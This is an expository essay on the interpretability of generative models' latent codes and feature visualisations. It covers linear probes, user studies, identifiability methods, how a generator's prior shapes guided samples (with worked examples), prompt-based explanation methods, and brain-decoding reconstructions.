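The autoencoders inside current image generators are trained mostly for accurate reconstruction, so they come close to a test of compression alone. Researchers can study their codes with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an image's label from a weighted sum of the numbers in its code.

*Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports about 5% accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet labels for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and about 63% for a code trained to align with a vision model that already separates objects well. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) also found very low accuracy for Stable Diffusion 2.1's code and much higher accuracy for CLIP and DINOv2 features.

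The first code must still contain information about the object, because the decoder can rebuild a recognisable dog from it, but no weighted sum of its numbers separates dogs from everything else. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) cautions against reading too much into a probe's success or failure. A probe can succeed when most of the variation in a code has nothing to do with the label, and it can fail on a code that represents its properties linearly but packs many of them into too few dimensions. Even the 63% result uses the whole code, whereas a traversal changes only one of its numbers.

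### Whether people can use the dimensions

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested the codes on people. Participants saw two generated images and tried to make the first match the second by adjusting a set of controls, mostly sliders, one for each number in the code. A match required 90% agreement for simple shapes and curves, and 75% for handwritten digits. Participants could skip a puzzle after 30 seconds, or 45 for digits.

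A person who understands the sliders can set them one by one rather than having to make small random changes and watch the agreement score.

Thirty people recruited online worked with the shapes or the curves, and each used all the models for that data set. Another 105 worked with the digits, 15 for each model. The team compared plain autoencoders and VAEs with codes built from the true properties of the shapes and curves. No such code exists for handwritten digits, so they added two models designed for disentanglement, InfoGAN and the β-TCVAE, and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE trained with the digits' identities. The table gives the results for five-number codes.

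| Images | Model | Reconstruction error | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | plain autoencoder | 6.5 | 15% |
| Shapes | VAE | 8.1 | 51% |
| Shapes | true properties | 8.9 | 75% |
| Curves | plain autoencoder | 0.6 | 34% |
| Curves | VAE | 3.3 | 63% |
| Curves | true properties | 0.0 | 83% |
| Digits | plain autoencoder | 15.5 | 38% |
| Digits | VAE | 16.2 | 40% |
| Digits | InfoGAN | not given | 51% |
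| Digits | β-TCVAE | 25.4 | 62% |
| Digits | semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 20.8 | 73% |

For digits, the plain autoencoder rebuilt images most accurately but was the hardest to use. This may be partly because a model that can draw a wider range of images also gives participants more wrong images to search through. But the semi-supervised model had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary β-TCVAE, and people still solved more puzzles with it.

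The digit results may even overstate how well the plain autoencoder did, because the team excluded participants who solved none of their seven puzzles. With codes of ten numbers, 42% of participants passed this and the other checks for the plain autoencoder, compared with 88% for the semi-supervised model.

Ten further participants described their thoughts while working with digits. All ten found the semi-supervised model easier to understand than the plain autoencoder, and they called its digit control "number", "digit" or "class". Only about a fifth of them could label any given dimension of the plain autoencoder. In a smaller session with the shapes, one person said that two of the VAE's sliders moved the object "in the diagonal way". The rotation argument predicts this, because horizontal and vertical position change the pixels about equally.

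The team also ran a more conventional test, in which participants saw static pictures, either latent traversals or sets of examples, and judged whether one hidden number was low, medium or high. Neither version clearly separated good codes from bad ones. For the curves, people who saw examples answered 81% of questions correctly with the plain autoencoder but only 65% with the true properties. Participants said they matched pictures by eye, and the plain autoencoder's examples were sometimes so alike that this was easy. A viewer can therefore do well on such a test without knowing what the dimension means.

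### Labels and assumptions that restore a unique code

A code is identifiable if the data determine it, apart from harmless differences such as the order and scale of its numbers. The main reply to the impossibility theorem is that extra information or assumptions can make a code identifiable. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes auxiliary information, such as a label for each image, as a central way to do this.

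In the disc example, labels can help rule out a rotated code. Suppose size has a variance of 4 and position a variance of 1 among images labelled A, both have a variance of 1 among images labelled B, and the two properties are independent within each label. In the rotated code, u and v have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 among the A images, so the code doesn't fit a model that requires independence within each label. With A images alone, a rotation could still meet that requirement if the scale of size were first halved, because both properties would then have a variance of 1. But the same rescaling reduces the variance of size among the B images to 1/4, so the rotated values are correlated there.

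*Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called CLAP, which is built on this principle. CLAP trains two VAEs with a shared decoder. One receives the labels as input, which makes the code identifiable, and the other learns to predict the labels from the image alone. The proof assumes that the relevant properties are independent within each label, that their distribution changes enough between labels, and that different properties always give different images. Under these assumptions and with unlimited data, CLAP recovers the true properties up to order and scale.

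On three artificial data sets, the traversals matched the known properties, and CLAP predicted the labels with over 99% accuracy. When the team removed the part that uses labels as input, the predictions stayed accurate, but several properties changed together in one traversal. Accurate prediction, like accurate reconstruction, therefore didn't require a meaningful code. CLAP also recovered the properties less well when only one label was available.

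The team then applied CLAP to chest X-rays with 14 disease labels. A comparison method predicted the diseases about as accurately as CLAP (89.8% against 90.3%), but its traversals changed the shapes of the heart and lungs together, while CLAP's changed them separately. Nobody knows the true properties behind real X-rays, so this result is encouraging but doesn't confirm the theory. A person still has to look at each traversal and name it.

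Other work uses no labels and restricts the decoder instead. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires different numbers in the code to have orthogonal effects on the image, which means that if the pixel changes caused by one number are multiplied by those caused by another, the products sum to zero. For example, growing a disc adds white on both sides, while moving it adds white on one side and removes it from the other, so the products cancel. The paper proves that enforcing this property, which ordinary VAEs tend towards by accident, makes the code identifiable.

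*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) trains a plain autoencoder and then applies independent component analysis, which rotates the code until its numbers are as independent as possible. On artificial data that fitted the theory's assumptions, this method beat specialised disentanglement models most of the time.

These results address the theorem, but they rely on labels or restrictions, so they do not make compression sufficient. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* argues that "factors" have no semantic meaning without identifiability. That is plausible, but a unique code may still not be meaningful. For example, a method could recover a property of X-rays exactly, and a doctor might still not recognise it.

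### Testing a dimension by changing it

A researcher can also test what each number in a finished code does. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) change one number, decode the result into an image, and pass that image back through the encoder. They record how far each number in the new code has moved, then repeat the process for every number to build a table of effects. If changing a number barely moves its own value in the new code, that number has probably collapsed. If changing it moves other numbers, it is linked to them.

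The team applied this to a VAE that compresses each image into 24 numbers, trained on artificial scenes of coloured objects. Two of the numbers jointly controlled the floor's colour, so varying each one separately would have given an incomplete account of both. In another case, a number was correlated with the object's size only because a different number affected both.

The method finds relations inside the code without labels, but it can't solve the rotation problem. If the encoder and decoder for the rotated disc code work perfectly, changing u produces a disc with a new size and position, which the encoder turns back into the new u and the old v. The table of effects therefore looks as clean as it would if u and v were size and position. To find the mixture, the researcher has to compare the changes with known properties of the images, and Leeb and colleagues use labels for this step.

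### A latent space arranged by activation

In November 2026, *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues) introduced Vis-Lens, a method designed to generate pictures that raise or lower the activity of a brain region or a unit in an artificial network. CLIP first converts an image into a list of 1,024 numbers. A VAE compresses this list into a code, which Vis-Lens arranges around the feature under study, and then rebuilds the list from the code. Stable Diffusion turns the rebuilt list into a picture.

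An ordinary VAE pulls the encoding of every image towards the same standard normal distribution. Vis-Lens instead sets two centres in advance and uses the recorded activation r of each training image to choose its target. Images with positive r are pulled towards one centre, and all others towards the second. The target distribution has a standard deviation of |λ/(r + ε)|, where λ is a fixed setting and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The KL term divides the squared distance from the centre by the square of this standard deviation, so doubling the activation makes the pull about four times as strong.

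The trained space has two clusters, one for high and one for low activation. The loss function is designed to produce two clusters whatever the brain region responds to, so their existence is not a discovery about the region. A region that responds to faces would have the same two clusters as one that responds to buildings. A region that responds to faces and, separately, to tools would have a single high-activation cluster for both.

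The space can still be informative. The encoder receives only the image's CLIP description, never its activation, so it can place new photographs in the right cluster only if that description contains information about the region's response. Shuffling the activations among the training images would remove this ability, although minimizing the loss would still favor two clusters.

To make a picture, Vis-Lens moves an image's code z part of the way towards a centre:

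z′ = α · centre + (1 − α) · z.

Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to blending the starting image's CLIP description with another description that is the same for every image. When α is 1, the result contains nothing of the starting image. The pictures for a region are therefore variations on one "high" prototype and one "low" prototype. If a region has several unrelated preferences, its high prototype may be an average that resembles none of them.

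Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared Vis-Lens with BrainACTIV, which moves CLIP descriptions along a single straight line. Vis-Lens produced larger decreases in activation in all seven brain regions in the main comparison. For increases, it did better in three regions, worse in three and equally well in one. Its separate centres for high and low activation therefore seem useful for steering, at least for decreasing activation.

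A trained predictor built on the vision model DINO estimated the activation changes, and no one viewed the pictures in a scanner. The predictor typically explains more than 60% of the variance in responses to photographs in higher visual regions. It doesn't use CLIP, so it provides a partly independent check, but it can be wrong about generated pictures that differ from the photographs it learned from. When the team substituted a predictor trained on another person's brain responses, most of the changes were similar, but the estimated decrease in a region associated with written words shrank from 0.279 to 0.089.

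They also tried the method on units in artificial networks, where activation can be measured directly. For one unit, both the photographs that activated it most and the generated pictures showed green plants and insects. For a unit in a vision transformer, a more complex type of network, the generated pictures raised the activation more than BrainACTIV's did, but the team describes the concept behind them as more ambiguous.

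## Which part of the picture comes from the generator

The criticism's second premise is that the generator's prior fills in whatever the feature leaves undetermined. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou et al.) derives a formula for how the prior and the feature combine, which researchers can use to work out when the prior will dominate what viewers see.

### How the prior and the feature combine

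Zhou and colleagues look for a whole collection of images, described by a probability q(x) for every image x. The collection's average activation has to reach a chosen level m. Apart from that, it should stay as close as possible to p(x), the images the generator produces without guidance. They measure closeness with the KL divergence, which also appears in the training objective of a VAE. If s(x) is the feature's activation (the a(x) of earlier formulas), the solution is

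q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β sets the strength of the guidance and is unrelated to the β of a VAE.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log(q/p) = βs − log Z. For any other collection r, it follows that

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + β · (average activation in r) − log Z.

We choose β so that the average activation in q is exactly m. Any r that meets the requirement has an average activation of at least m, so the middle term is at least βm. The first term is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise. So of all the collections that meet the requirement, q is the closest to the generator's own output. A higher target m requires a higher β, and if the unguided images already reach m, β is 0 and q is the same as p.

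Dividing the formula for one image by the formula for another removes Z:

q(x)/q(y) = p(x)/p(y) · exp(β(s(x) − s(y))).

If two images activate the feature equally, the exponential in the ratio of their probabilities is 1, so the guided samples contain them in the same proportion as the generator's ordinary output, however strong the guidance. Suppose a face unit responds equally to a face on a beach and a face in an office. If the generator produces the beach scene nine times as often as the office scene, nine out of ten guided samples showing either scene will show the beach, and a viewer may conclude that the beach matters to the unit.

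### Dogs, stripes and faces

An invented generator illustrates the effect. It draws dogs 70% of the time, stripes 25% and faces 5%. The feature's activation is 1 for dogs, 2 for stripes and 3 for faces. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three shares by e, e² and e³, which gives 1.90, 1.85 and 1.00. Dividing each product by their sum, Z = 4.75, gives the shares in the guided samples.

| | Dogs | Stripes | Faces |
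|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share without guidance | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Share at β = 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Share at β = 3 | 3% | 19% | 78% |
| Share at β = 1 with a uniform prior | 9% | 24% | 67% |

At β = 1, dogs are still the most common picture, even though the feature responds to them least. Without guidance, the generator draws 14 dogs for every face, and guidance multiplies the ratio of faces to dogs by only e² ≈ 7.4. With a generator that draws all three kinds equally often, the same guidance gives 67% faces.

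The most common content also changes with β. Dogs are most common until β reaches about 1.03, then stripes until about 1.61, then faces. Three researchers who set β to 0.9, 1.3 and 2 could therefore label the same feature "dog", "stripes" and "face", and each label would match a majority or near-majority of that researcher's pictures.

Searching for one best picture hides even more. The search maximises log p(x) + βs(x), which at β = 1 is 0.64 for a dog, 0.61 for stripes and 0.00 for a face. It returns only the dog, so a viewer can't tell that stripes scored almost as high.

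Keeping only images whose activation exceeds a threshold doesn't remove the prior either. With a threshold of 1.5, the remaining images are 83% stripes and 17% faces, the same five-to-one ratio as in the unguided output. Raising the threshold to 2.5 leaves only faces. Zhou and colleagues prefer the exponential formula partly because it avoids such jumps. They also prove that, for the same average activation, the formula never departs further from the prior than a threshold does.

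Suppose the feature responds most strongly to a checkerboard, with an activation of 5, but the generator never produces one. The checkerboard's prior is 0, and 0 · exp(5β) is 0 for every β, so no amount of guidance will produce it. If the generator instead produced one checkerboard in a million images, checkerboards would make up 0.6% of the guided samples at β = 3 and 76% at β = 6. A researcher who sees no checkerboards at moderate guidance can't tell whether the feature doesn't respond to them, the generator rarely produces them, or the generator can't produce them.

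### Comparing guided samples with unguided ones

The prior's influence can be removed from the example by generating a second set of pictures without guidance. Faces go from 5% to 21%, a factor of 4.2. Stripes go from 25% to 39%, a factor of 1.6, and dogs fall from 70% to 40%, a factor of 0.57. The logarithms of these factors are 1.44, 0.44 and −0.56. Each is exactly 1 apart from the next, just like the activations, because

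log(q/p) = βs − log Z

and log Z is the same for all three. The guided pictures alone suggest a dog feature, while the comparison puts faces first.

Fel and colleagues called it impossible to disentangle the contributions of the network and the generator. This is true of a single picture, since many combinations of generator prior and network feature could have produced it, but the claim is too strong for two sets of samples from the same generator.

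The comparison needs many samples to be reliable for rare content. A hundred unguided pictures should contain about five faces, but could easily contain two or eight by chance. With 21 faces among a hundred guided pictures, the logarithm of the ratio would then be 2.35 or 0.97 instead of 1.44. The checkerboard appears in neither set, so its ratio is undefined.

The comparison also can't separate things that the generator always draws together. If the generator draws whiskers on every cat and on nothing else, a whisker feature will make cats and whiskers more common by the same factor. Images that show one without the other would have to come from another source.

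When a category contains varied images, the ratio reflects the average of exp(βs) over the whole category. A few dogs with unusual markings could therefore account for most of an increase in dogs. Measuring the activation of each picture would show whether this had happened, and it is easy to do because the researcher already has the network.

### Tests on a real vision model

Zhou's team tested these ideas on features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one of DINOv3's middle layers, using a million ImageNet photographs, and treated each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary as a feature.

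Their sampler, EnergyDPS, starts from random noise, like any diffusion model. At each step, the diffusion model estimates what the finished image will look like. EnergyDPS computes the feature's activation for this estimate, works out how to change the noisy image to raise that activation, and adds a small change in that direction to the ordinary denoising step. The same diffusion model works for thousands of features without further training.

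This procedure follows the formula only approximately. Exact sampling would need a different correction at every noise level, and that correction is usually impossible to calculate because it depends on the guided distribution itself. Zhou and colleagues instead use the gradient at the estimated image, and they switch the guidance off when the activation passes a preset cap. Ratios between guided and unguided samples would therefore give only rough estimates of a real feature's preferences.

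#### Changing the prior

The team first replaced their usual generator, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. They scored the pictures for 100 randomly chosen features with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two automatic measures of image quality. The average QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while NRQM barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. The team concludes that a narrow prior can distort the explanation.

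That is plausible, but the scores don't measure what the pictures show. If the second premise is right, the face generator should have put eyes and mouths into pictures of features that have nothing to do with faces. Recording what appears in the two sets of pictures might settle whether it did.

Quality scores are also biased towards learned generators. Fel and colleagues left these generators out of their comparison because a learned prior forces pictures to resemble natural images and so guarantees good realism scores. EnergyDPS's lead over MACO on QualiCLIP (0.58 against 0.42) may partly reflect this bias, although raters who saw only the pictures also found those from EnergyDPS clearer.

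#### Changing the guidance strength

For one feature, which seems to respond to heart shapes, the team generated 2,000 unguided images and 2,000 at each of three guidance strengths. They compared the sets using KID, a measure of how much two sets of images differ as represented by a separate image classifier. The KID between two independent unguided sets was 0.32.

| Average activation | Distance from the unguided images (KID) |
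|---|---|
| 0.001 (no guidance) | 0.32 |
| 6.17 | 29.7 |
| 10.28 | 49.47 |
| 16.17 | 64.66 |

Stronger guidance moved the images further from the generator's ordinary output, as the formula predicts. This rules out the worst case, in which the feature has no effect and the generator produces its usual pictures. The distance doesn't measure how much of the remaining content comes from the prior, because images far from the ordinary output can still have backgrounds and objects typical of the generator.

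Pictures for another feature show a real case of the change of leader in the invented example. Pictures with low activation showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court. As activation rose, a tennis ball became the main content. The feature may respond weakly to courts and strongly to balls, or the generator may tend to draw courts wherever a ball might be. The team's example includes no unguided pictures to help decide between these explanations.

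#### Adding a text prompt

The most informative test adds a second score, f(x), for how well CLIP thinks an image matches a text prompt. The samples then follow

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x) + ηf(x)),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and η sets the weight of the text. Since exp(βs + ηf) equals exp(βs) · exp(ηf), the result is the same as using the original formula with a new prior proportional to p(x) · exp(ηf(x)). The test is in effect another change of prior, and this time the content is visible.

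In this experiment, the content changed although the feature's activation hardly moved. The prompt described a great white shark swimming in clear blue water. The team repeated the test with a reference image instead of the prompt, rewarding samples whose pixels were close to it. The samples increasingly resembled the reference, again at nearly the same activation.

Both versions are good evidence that another signal can take over a picture's content, but weaker evidence of how often that happens in practice. The team deliberately steered the pictures towards a shark or a reference image, and a generator's ordinary tendencies may have a weaker effect. The team also showed only a few pictures.

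### Codes outside the training range

If a generator rarely or never draws something within its normal range of codes, a search could in principle go beyond that range, because the decoder of an autoencoder or a GAN returns an image for any list of numbers. But training doesn't determine what the decoder draws for codes unlike the ones it was trained on.

Suppose one number z in the code normally lies between −2.5 and 2.5, and the decoder sets the brightness of one pixel to 0.5 + 0.1z and of its neighbour to 0.5 − 0.1z, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Within the normal range, both pixels stay between 0.25 and 0.75. At z = 10, the formulas give 1.5 and −0.5, which the screen shows as pure white and pure black, making the soft edge between the pixels hard.

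Real decoders behave similarly far from their training codes. Many consist of piecewise-linear layers, so the decoder follows a single straight-line rule within each region of the code space. Beyond the last boundary in a given direction, the same rule continues indefinitely. If z controls the direction a face points, a value of 10 will probably exaggerate the last pixel changes until the face becomes a smear of extreme colours, rather than turn the face further than in any training photograph.

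A search can end up at codes outside their usual range, because the network under study may respond strongly to harsh edges and colours that were absent from its training photographs. The resulting picture then shows a decoder failure that happens to activate the feature. Nguyen and colleagues clipped the code to its usual range, which avoids much of this problem. But clipping also restores the limits of the prior, so the search can't find an unusual image that needs an extreme code.

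A code can be unfamiliar to the decoder even when each of its numbers is in its usual range. Take a VAE whose code has 100 independent standard normal numbers. The most probable value of each is 0, but a typical code has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) of about √100 = 10. A code of 100 zeros has length 0 and is unlike nearly everything the decoder received. The chance that a random code is shorter than 5 is less than one in a million, according to a bound in *A Distributional View*. A strong penalty on code length can therefore push a search into another unfamiliar region, close to the centre.

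Unusual combinations of values in a code also cause trouble. A traversal, for example, can reach pairs of values that never occurred together in training. One way to look for such codes is to pass the decoded image back through the encoder, as Leeb and colleagues did in their work on interventions. If the new code is far from the original, the decoder probably did not draw what the original code normally stands for.

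### What a prompt can express

Methods such as DEXTER search for a text prompt instead of a latent code. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a way around the limits of a GAN. It argues that a search like the one from 2016 can only find images from the GAN's training distribution, and so may hide what a classifier has learned.

DiffExplainer optimises a "soft prompt", a short list of vectors in the format that a text encoder uses for words, though the vectors need not match any actual word. It updates these vectors using gradients backpropagated from the classifier. Each step uses new random noise, so the prompt has to work for many different images and can't depend on one lucky start.

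Pennisi and colleagues compared the two approaches on CaffeNet's labels. For "bee", the GAN search produced bees, while DiffExplainer produced flowers. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled, and for "flagpole" it produced the US flag. The researchers take the flowers as a sign that CaffeNet uses flowers to recognise bees, and say that the GAN's pictures could conceal this.

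The flower pictures suggest that flowers can activate the "bee" unit, but the comparison doesn't show that the GAN's range kept the search from finding flowers. The GAN had learned from ImageNet, where many bees sit on flowers, so it could probably draw both. The search may have produced bees because they activate the unit more. However, a viewer who saw only the flower pictures might think the unit doesn't respond to bees. Stable Diffusion also tends to draw some things more than others, and the team did not compare the flowers with what it draws from an unrelated prompt.

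A researcher can also fix part of the prompt. When "a texture of" or "a shape of" is placed before the optimised vectors, DiffExplainer produces textures or shapes that activate the label. This is useful for investigating a specific question, but some of the picture's form then comes from the researcher's words.

When looking for incidental features that a network associates with a label, such as rocks with "marmot", Pennisi's team maximised the internal feature and the label's score together. They did this because their automatic test measured how much of each picture the labelled object filled. The label's score plays the same role in Zhou's formula as the shark prompt. The picture may therefore show what raises the label's score as well as what the feature responds to. Zhou and colleagues accept this mixture when explaining a label but object to it when explaining an internal feature.

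#### Real words instead of vectors

DEXTER uses a prompt made of actual words. A language model, BERT, fills the gaps in the prompt, and a learned set of vectors steers which words BERT outputs. The words are easy to read, but BERT is biased toward likely words, which adds another prior.

The *DEXTER* team tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet labels by generating 100 images for each and counting how many activated the right label.

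| Prompt | Images that activated the label, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One optimised word | 24 |
| One optimised word, with an extra training signal | 44 |
| Several optimised words | 12 |
| Several optimised words, with an extra training signal | 75 |
| The label's own name | 65 |

The extra signal favours words that have worked well on average so far. Longer prompts did worse than single words without this signal, but much better with it. A prompt method is therefore limited both by what the words can express and by whether the search can find the right ones. For labels linked to incidental features, the optimised prompts scored 63 against 43 for the label's name, so they captured something that the object's name did not.

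The team also tested whether misleading starting words would affect the result. When they started with "lion" for the label "tiger", the search still recovered features relevant to tigers. In another test, adding the most prominent visual cue from each written explanation to the prompt raised the activation. These results count against the worry that the explanation depends on the starting words or names cues that the feature doesn't respond to. They reveal less about the influence of the generator's prior, because Stable Diffusion drew all the test images.

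#### The bottleneck argument

Zhou and colleagues argue that a prompt method can only find collections of images that some prompt describes. If the ideal collection q is not among them, the method has to settle for another. They prove that any prompt's collection r with an average activation of at least m satisfies

KL(r‖p) ≥ KL(q‖p) + KL(r‖q).

The prompt's images must be further from the generator's ordinary output than the ideal images are, by at least the distance between r and q.

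At β = 1, the invented generator's guided samples have an average activation of 1.81 and a distance of 0.25 from the prior. Suppose that each prompt can ask for only dogs, only stripes or only faces. Images of dogs have an average activation below 1.81. Images of stripes average 2, but at a distance of log(1/0.25) = 1.39. The method would show only stripes, although the feature responds more to faces. If it maximised activation, as DiffExplainer does, it would show only faces and miss the response to stripes.

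The same inequality holds for any restricted set of images, including those a GAN can produce. For prompts, how much it matters depends on how well they can describe the feature. They can probably come close for an ordinary label such as "tiger", but internal features can be harder to describe. The high-low frequency detectors had no name until researchers invented one, and a text-to-image model's training data may not include a caption that describes such a pattern.

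The direct evidence is limited. For a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wings, the best picture Zhou's team got with DEXTER produced an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This is only one feature, and the team describes the search as unstable, so it may have missed words that would have produced a stronger activation.

DiffExplainer did much better. Its average activation across 100 random features was 15.3, slightly below EnergyDPS's 16.2, so its soft prompts can activate internal features. Zhou's team compared the pictures by eye and reports that DiffExplainer's often differed in content from the photographs that activate the same features most, while EnergyDPS's were closer. If this holds up, using prompts hinders showing the right content more than it hinders strong activation.

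### MACO's attempt to do without a learned generator

A researcher who distrusts learned generators can try to avoid them, as MACO does by fixing the strengths of an image's waves and searching only for their phases. Older searches had failed on newer networks. The pictures they made for a vision transformer were impossible to read because they contained far more fine detail than photographs do.

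With r for the fixed strengths, averaged over the photographs in ImageNet, and φ for the phases, the picture is

x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ)).

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together to give an image. At each step, MACO takes random crops of the picture, adds noise to them and changes the phases to raise the feature's activation. The waves' strengths are fixed, so fine detail can't build up beyond its usual level. The search needs no penalty weight and has half as many numbers to adjust.

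Nothing in this procedure has learned what a dog or a face looks like. If a MACO picture shows a dog's head, the arrangement must have come from the network under study, apart from any patterns viewers read into it. Fel and colleagues also tested their pictures on six other classifiers. For pictures made for a ResNet's labels, these classifiers gave the intended label 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for pictures made with an older method. The content was therefore not just a quirk of one network, although networks trained on the same photographs may share quirks.

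In terms of Zhou's formula, MACO's prior p is the same for every image with the average wave strengths and 0 for all others. This rules out a full image of a perfect checkerboard, which consists of a few strong waves, whereas the average photograph contains waves of every size and direction. MACO can at most arrange its waves to suggest a checkerboard in part of the picture. The prior also excludes almost every individual photograph, because almost none matches the average strengths exactly.

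However, MACO allows many images that look like nothing in the world. Random phases produce cloudy textures, so its pictures are often hard to read. MACO constrains objects and scenes much less than a diffusion model does, but it strictly controls the amount of detail. Fel and colleagues concede that this control may get in the way, for instance when the network relies on a feature unrelated to the object.

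### The case for a prior

Defenders of generated pictures can reply that no readable method is free of a prior. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert already argued in *Feature Visualization* that useful pictures require some prior, penalty or constraint. Zhou's formula makes the point exact. A search that maximises s(x) − λR(x), where R is a hand-made penalty, finds the most probable image under

q(x) ∝ exp(−λR(x)) · exp(s(x)).

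The penalty's exponential takes the place of p(x). If λ is 1 and two images activate the feature equally, the method treats the one whose penalty is 2 points higher as e² ≈ 7.4 times less probable. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels is thus a prior in favour of smooth images. It suppresses real edges as well as noise, so a feature that responds to fine stripes may look like one that responds to blurred bands.

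Every readable picture involves a choice of prior. Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for using natural images. People can inspect them directly, and DINOv3 learned from them, so describing its features in that form should lose little. They don't equate realism with interpretability, and they recommend a different reference where people can't read the raw data. For one method of mapping rock underground, for example, they would use the finished maps instead of the recorded waves.

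How common different photographs are also matters in practice, to someone who wants to know which everyday photographs will activate a feature. If dogs really are 14 times as common as faces, many moderate activations will come from dogs, and the 40% in the invented example is useful information. It misleads only when a researcher reads it as the feature's preference. Most labels are meant to describe that preference, so the comparison with unguided samples is the better guide for labelling.

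This defence works only to the extent that the generator's prior matches the images the network will process. A face generator is a poor match for DINOv3. An ImageNet generator is a much better match, but it would be a poor choice for a network used on chest X-rays.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of natural images would miss some of what a unit responds to. CaffeNet classified a fine-grained pattern as a bell pepper, which is a real case of the checkerboard problem. A generator trained on photographs would almost never produce that pattern, so its pictures would not show that the "bell pepper" unit also responds to things other than peppers.

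A search with few constraints can at least show that the generator's pictures leave out whatever activates the feature most. In the invented example, such a search would reach an activation of 5, while the generator's best picture reaches only 3. Bladon and Bent found a gap of this kind in their model of brain responses, where an optimised image produced a far stronger response than a photograph of a face. A large gap doesn't show what the missing content means, and that content may be noise that never occurs in real images.

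## The same problem in pictures decoded from brain activity

A researcher who generates a picture for a network feature has no correct picture to compare it with, but a researcher decoding brain activity does. A volunteer looks at a photograph in a scanner, and a computer tries to rebuild the photograph from the recorded brain activity. Comparing the result with the original photograph makes anything the generator added obvious.

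In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested two well-known methods for decoding pictures from brain activity. They concluded that the realistic pictures came largely from recognising a familiar category and using a diffusion model to generate the rest.

### From brain activity to a picture

The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. A translator, often a linear regression, predicts a latent code from the voxel values, and a generator turns the code into a picture. The translator has to learn from pairs of images and scans, which are expensive to collect, while the generator has usually learned from a vast number of images the volunteer never saw.

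The two methods are StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto, and Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both predict the code of a VAE, whose decoder produces a rough image. They also predict CLIP features, including features of the photograph's human-written captions. A diffusion model uses the CLIP features to turn the rough image into a finished picture.

For comparison, Shirakawa's team used iCNN, a method from 2019 that resembles feature inversion. It predicts the activations of VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, then searches for an image that produces those activations. Two members of the team helped develop iCNN.

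### Tests on unfamiliar images

Both criticised methods were developed on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which has up to 30,000 brain recordings for each of eight volunteers. The team also tried them on Deeprecon, a smaller collection whose test photographs show categories absent from the training photographs. Its test images also include simple artificial shapes. Deeprecon had no captions, so the team paid online workers to write five for each training image. The team used data from one volunteer in each collection.

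On NSD, Brain-Diffuser reproduced most of the layout and content of the photographs. On Deeprecon, both methods did much worse, but their pictures still looked realistic. Even when the volunteer had looked at a plain geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic image that looked little like it. A viewer without the original would have had no reason to doubt the detail in that image, though the volunteer had seen none of it. iCNN gave recognisable results on both collections.

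To find out why NSD was easier, the team plotted the CLIP features of its captions on a map that places similar items close together. The captions formed about 40 clusters, and one word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis", could describe each. The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs and often closely matched one of them in subject and layout. A decoder could therefore do well on NSD by identifying the cluster and drawing a typical member.

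The team then checked whether the predicted CLIP features contained anything more specific. They compared each prediction with the true features of the test photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. The test photograph was almost never the closest of the 8,860. The test is hard because a random guess would succeed only 0.01% of the time, and even a good prediction could be slightly closer to another photograph. But iCNN's predicted activations did moderately well on the same test, so the brain recordings contained more detail than the CLIP predictions captured.

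In another test, the team removed a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training data and then had the translator make predictions about skiing photographs. The predictions tended to fall into other clusters, and for many of the removed clusters, none were correct. Accuracy was much higher when a training set of the same size included the cluster. For these features, the translator worked mainly as a classifier for categories in its training data.

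### Why predictions stay close to the training codes

The usual translator is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. Let each row of X be the brain recording for one training image, and each row of Y the latent code of that image. The fitted weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. For a new recording x, the predicted code is

ŷ = Wᵀx = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x = Σ mᵢyᵢ.

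Here yᵢ is the code of training image i, and mᵢ is entry i of the vector X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training images' codes, whatever the volunteer sees.

Suppose a code has three numbers, one each for giraffes, aeroplanes and circles. If the training images show only giraffes, with the code (1, 0, 0), and aeroplanes, with the code (0, 1, 0), every prediction has 0 as its third number. When the volunteer looks at a circle, the generator receives a mixture of giraffe and aeroplane and draws a picture from that. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

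In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) note that the weighted sum is a strict limit only if there are fewer training images than numbers in the code. With more images, the problem is instead that the regression favours directions in which the training codes vary a lot.

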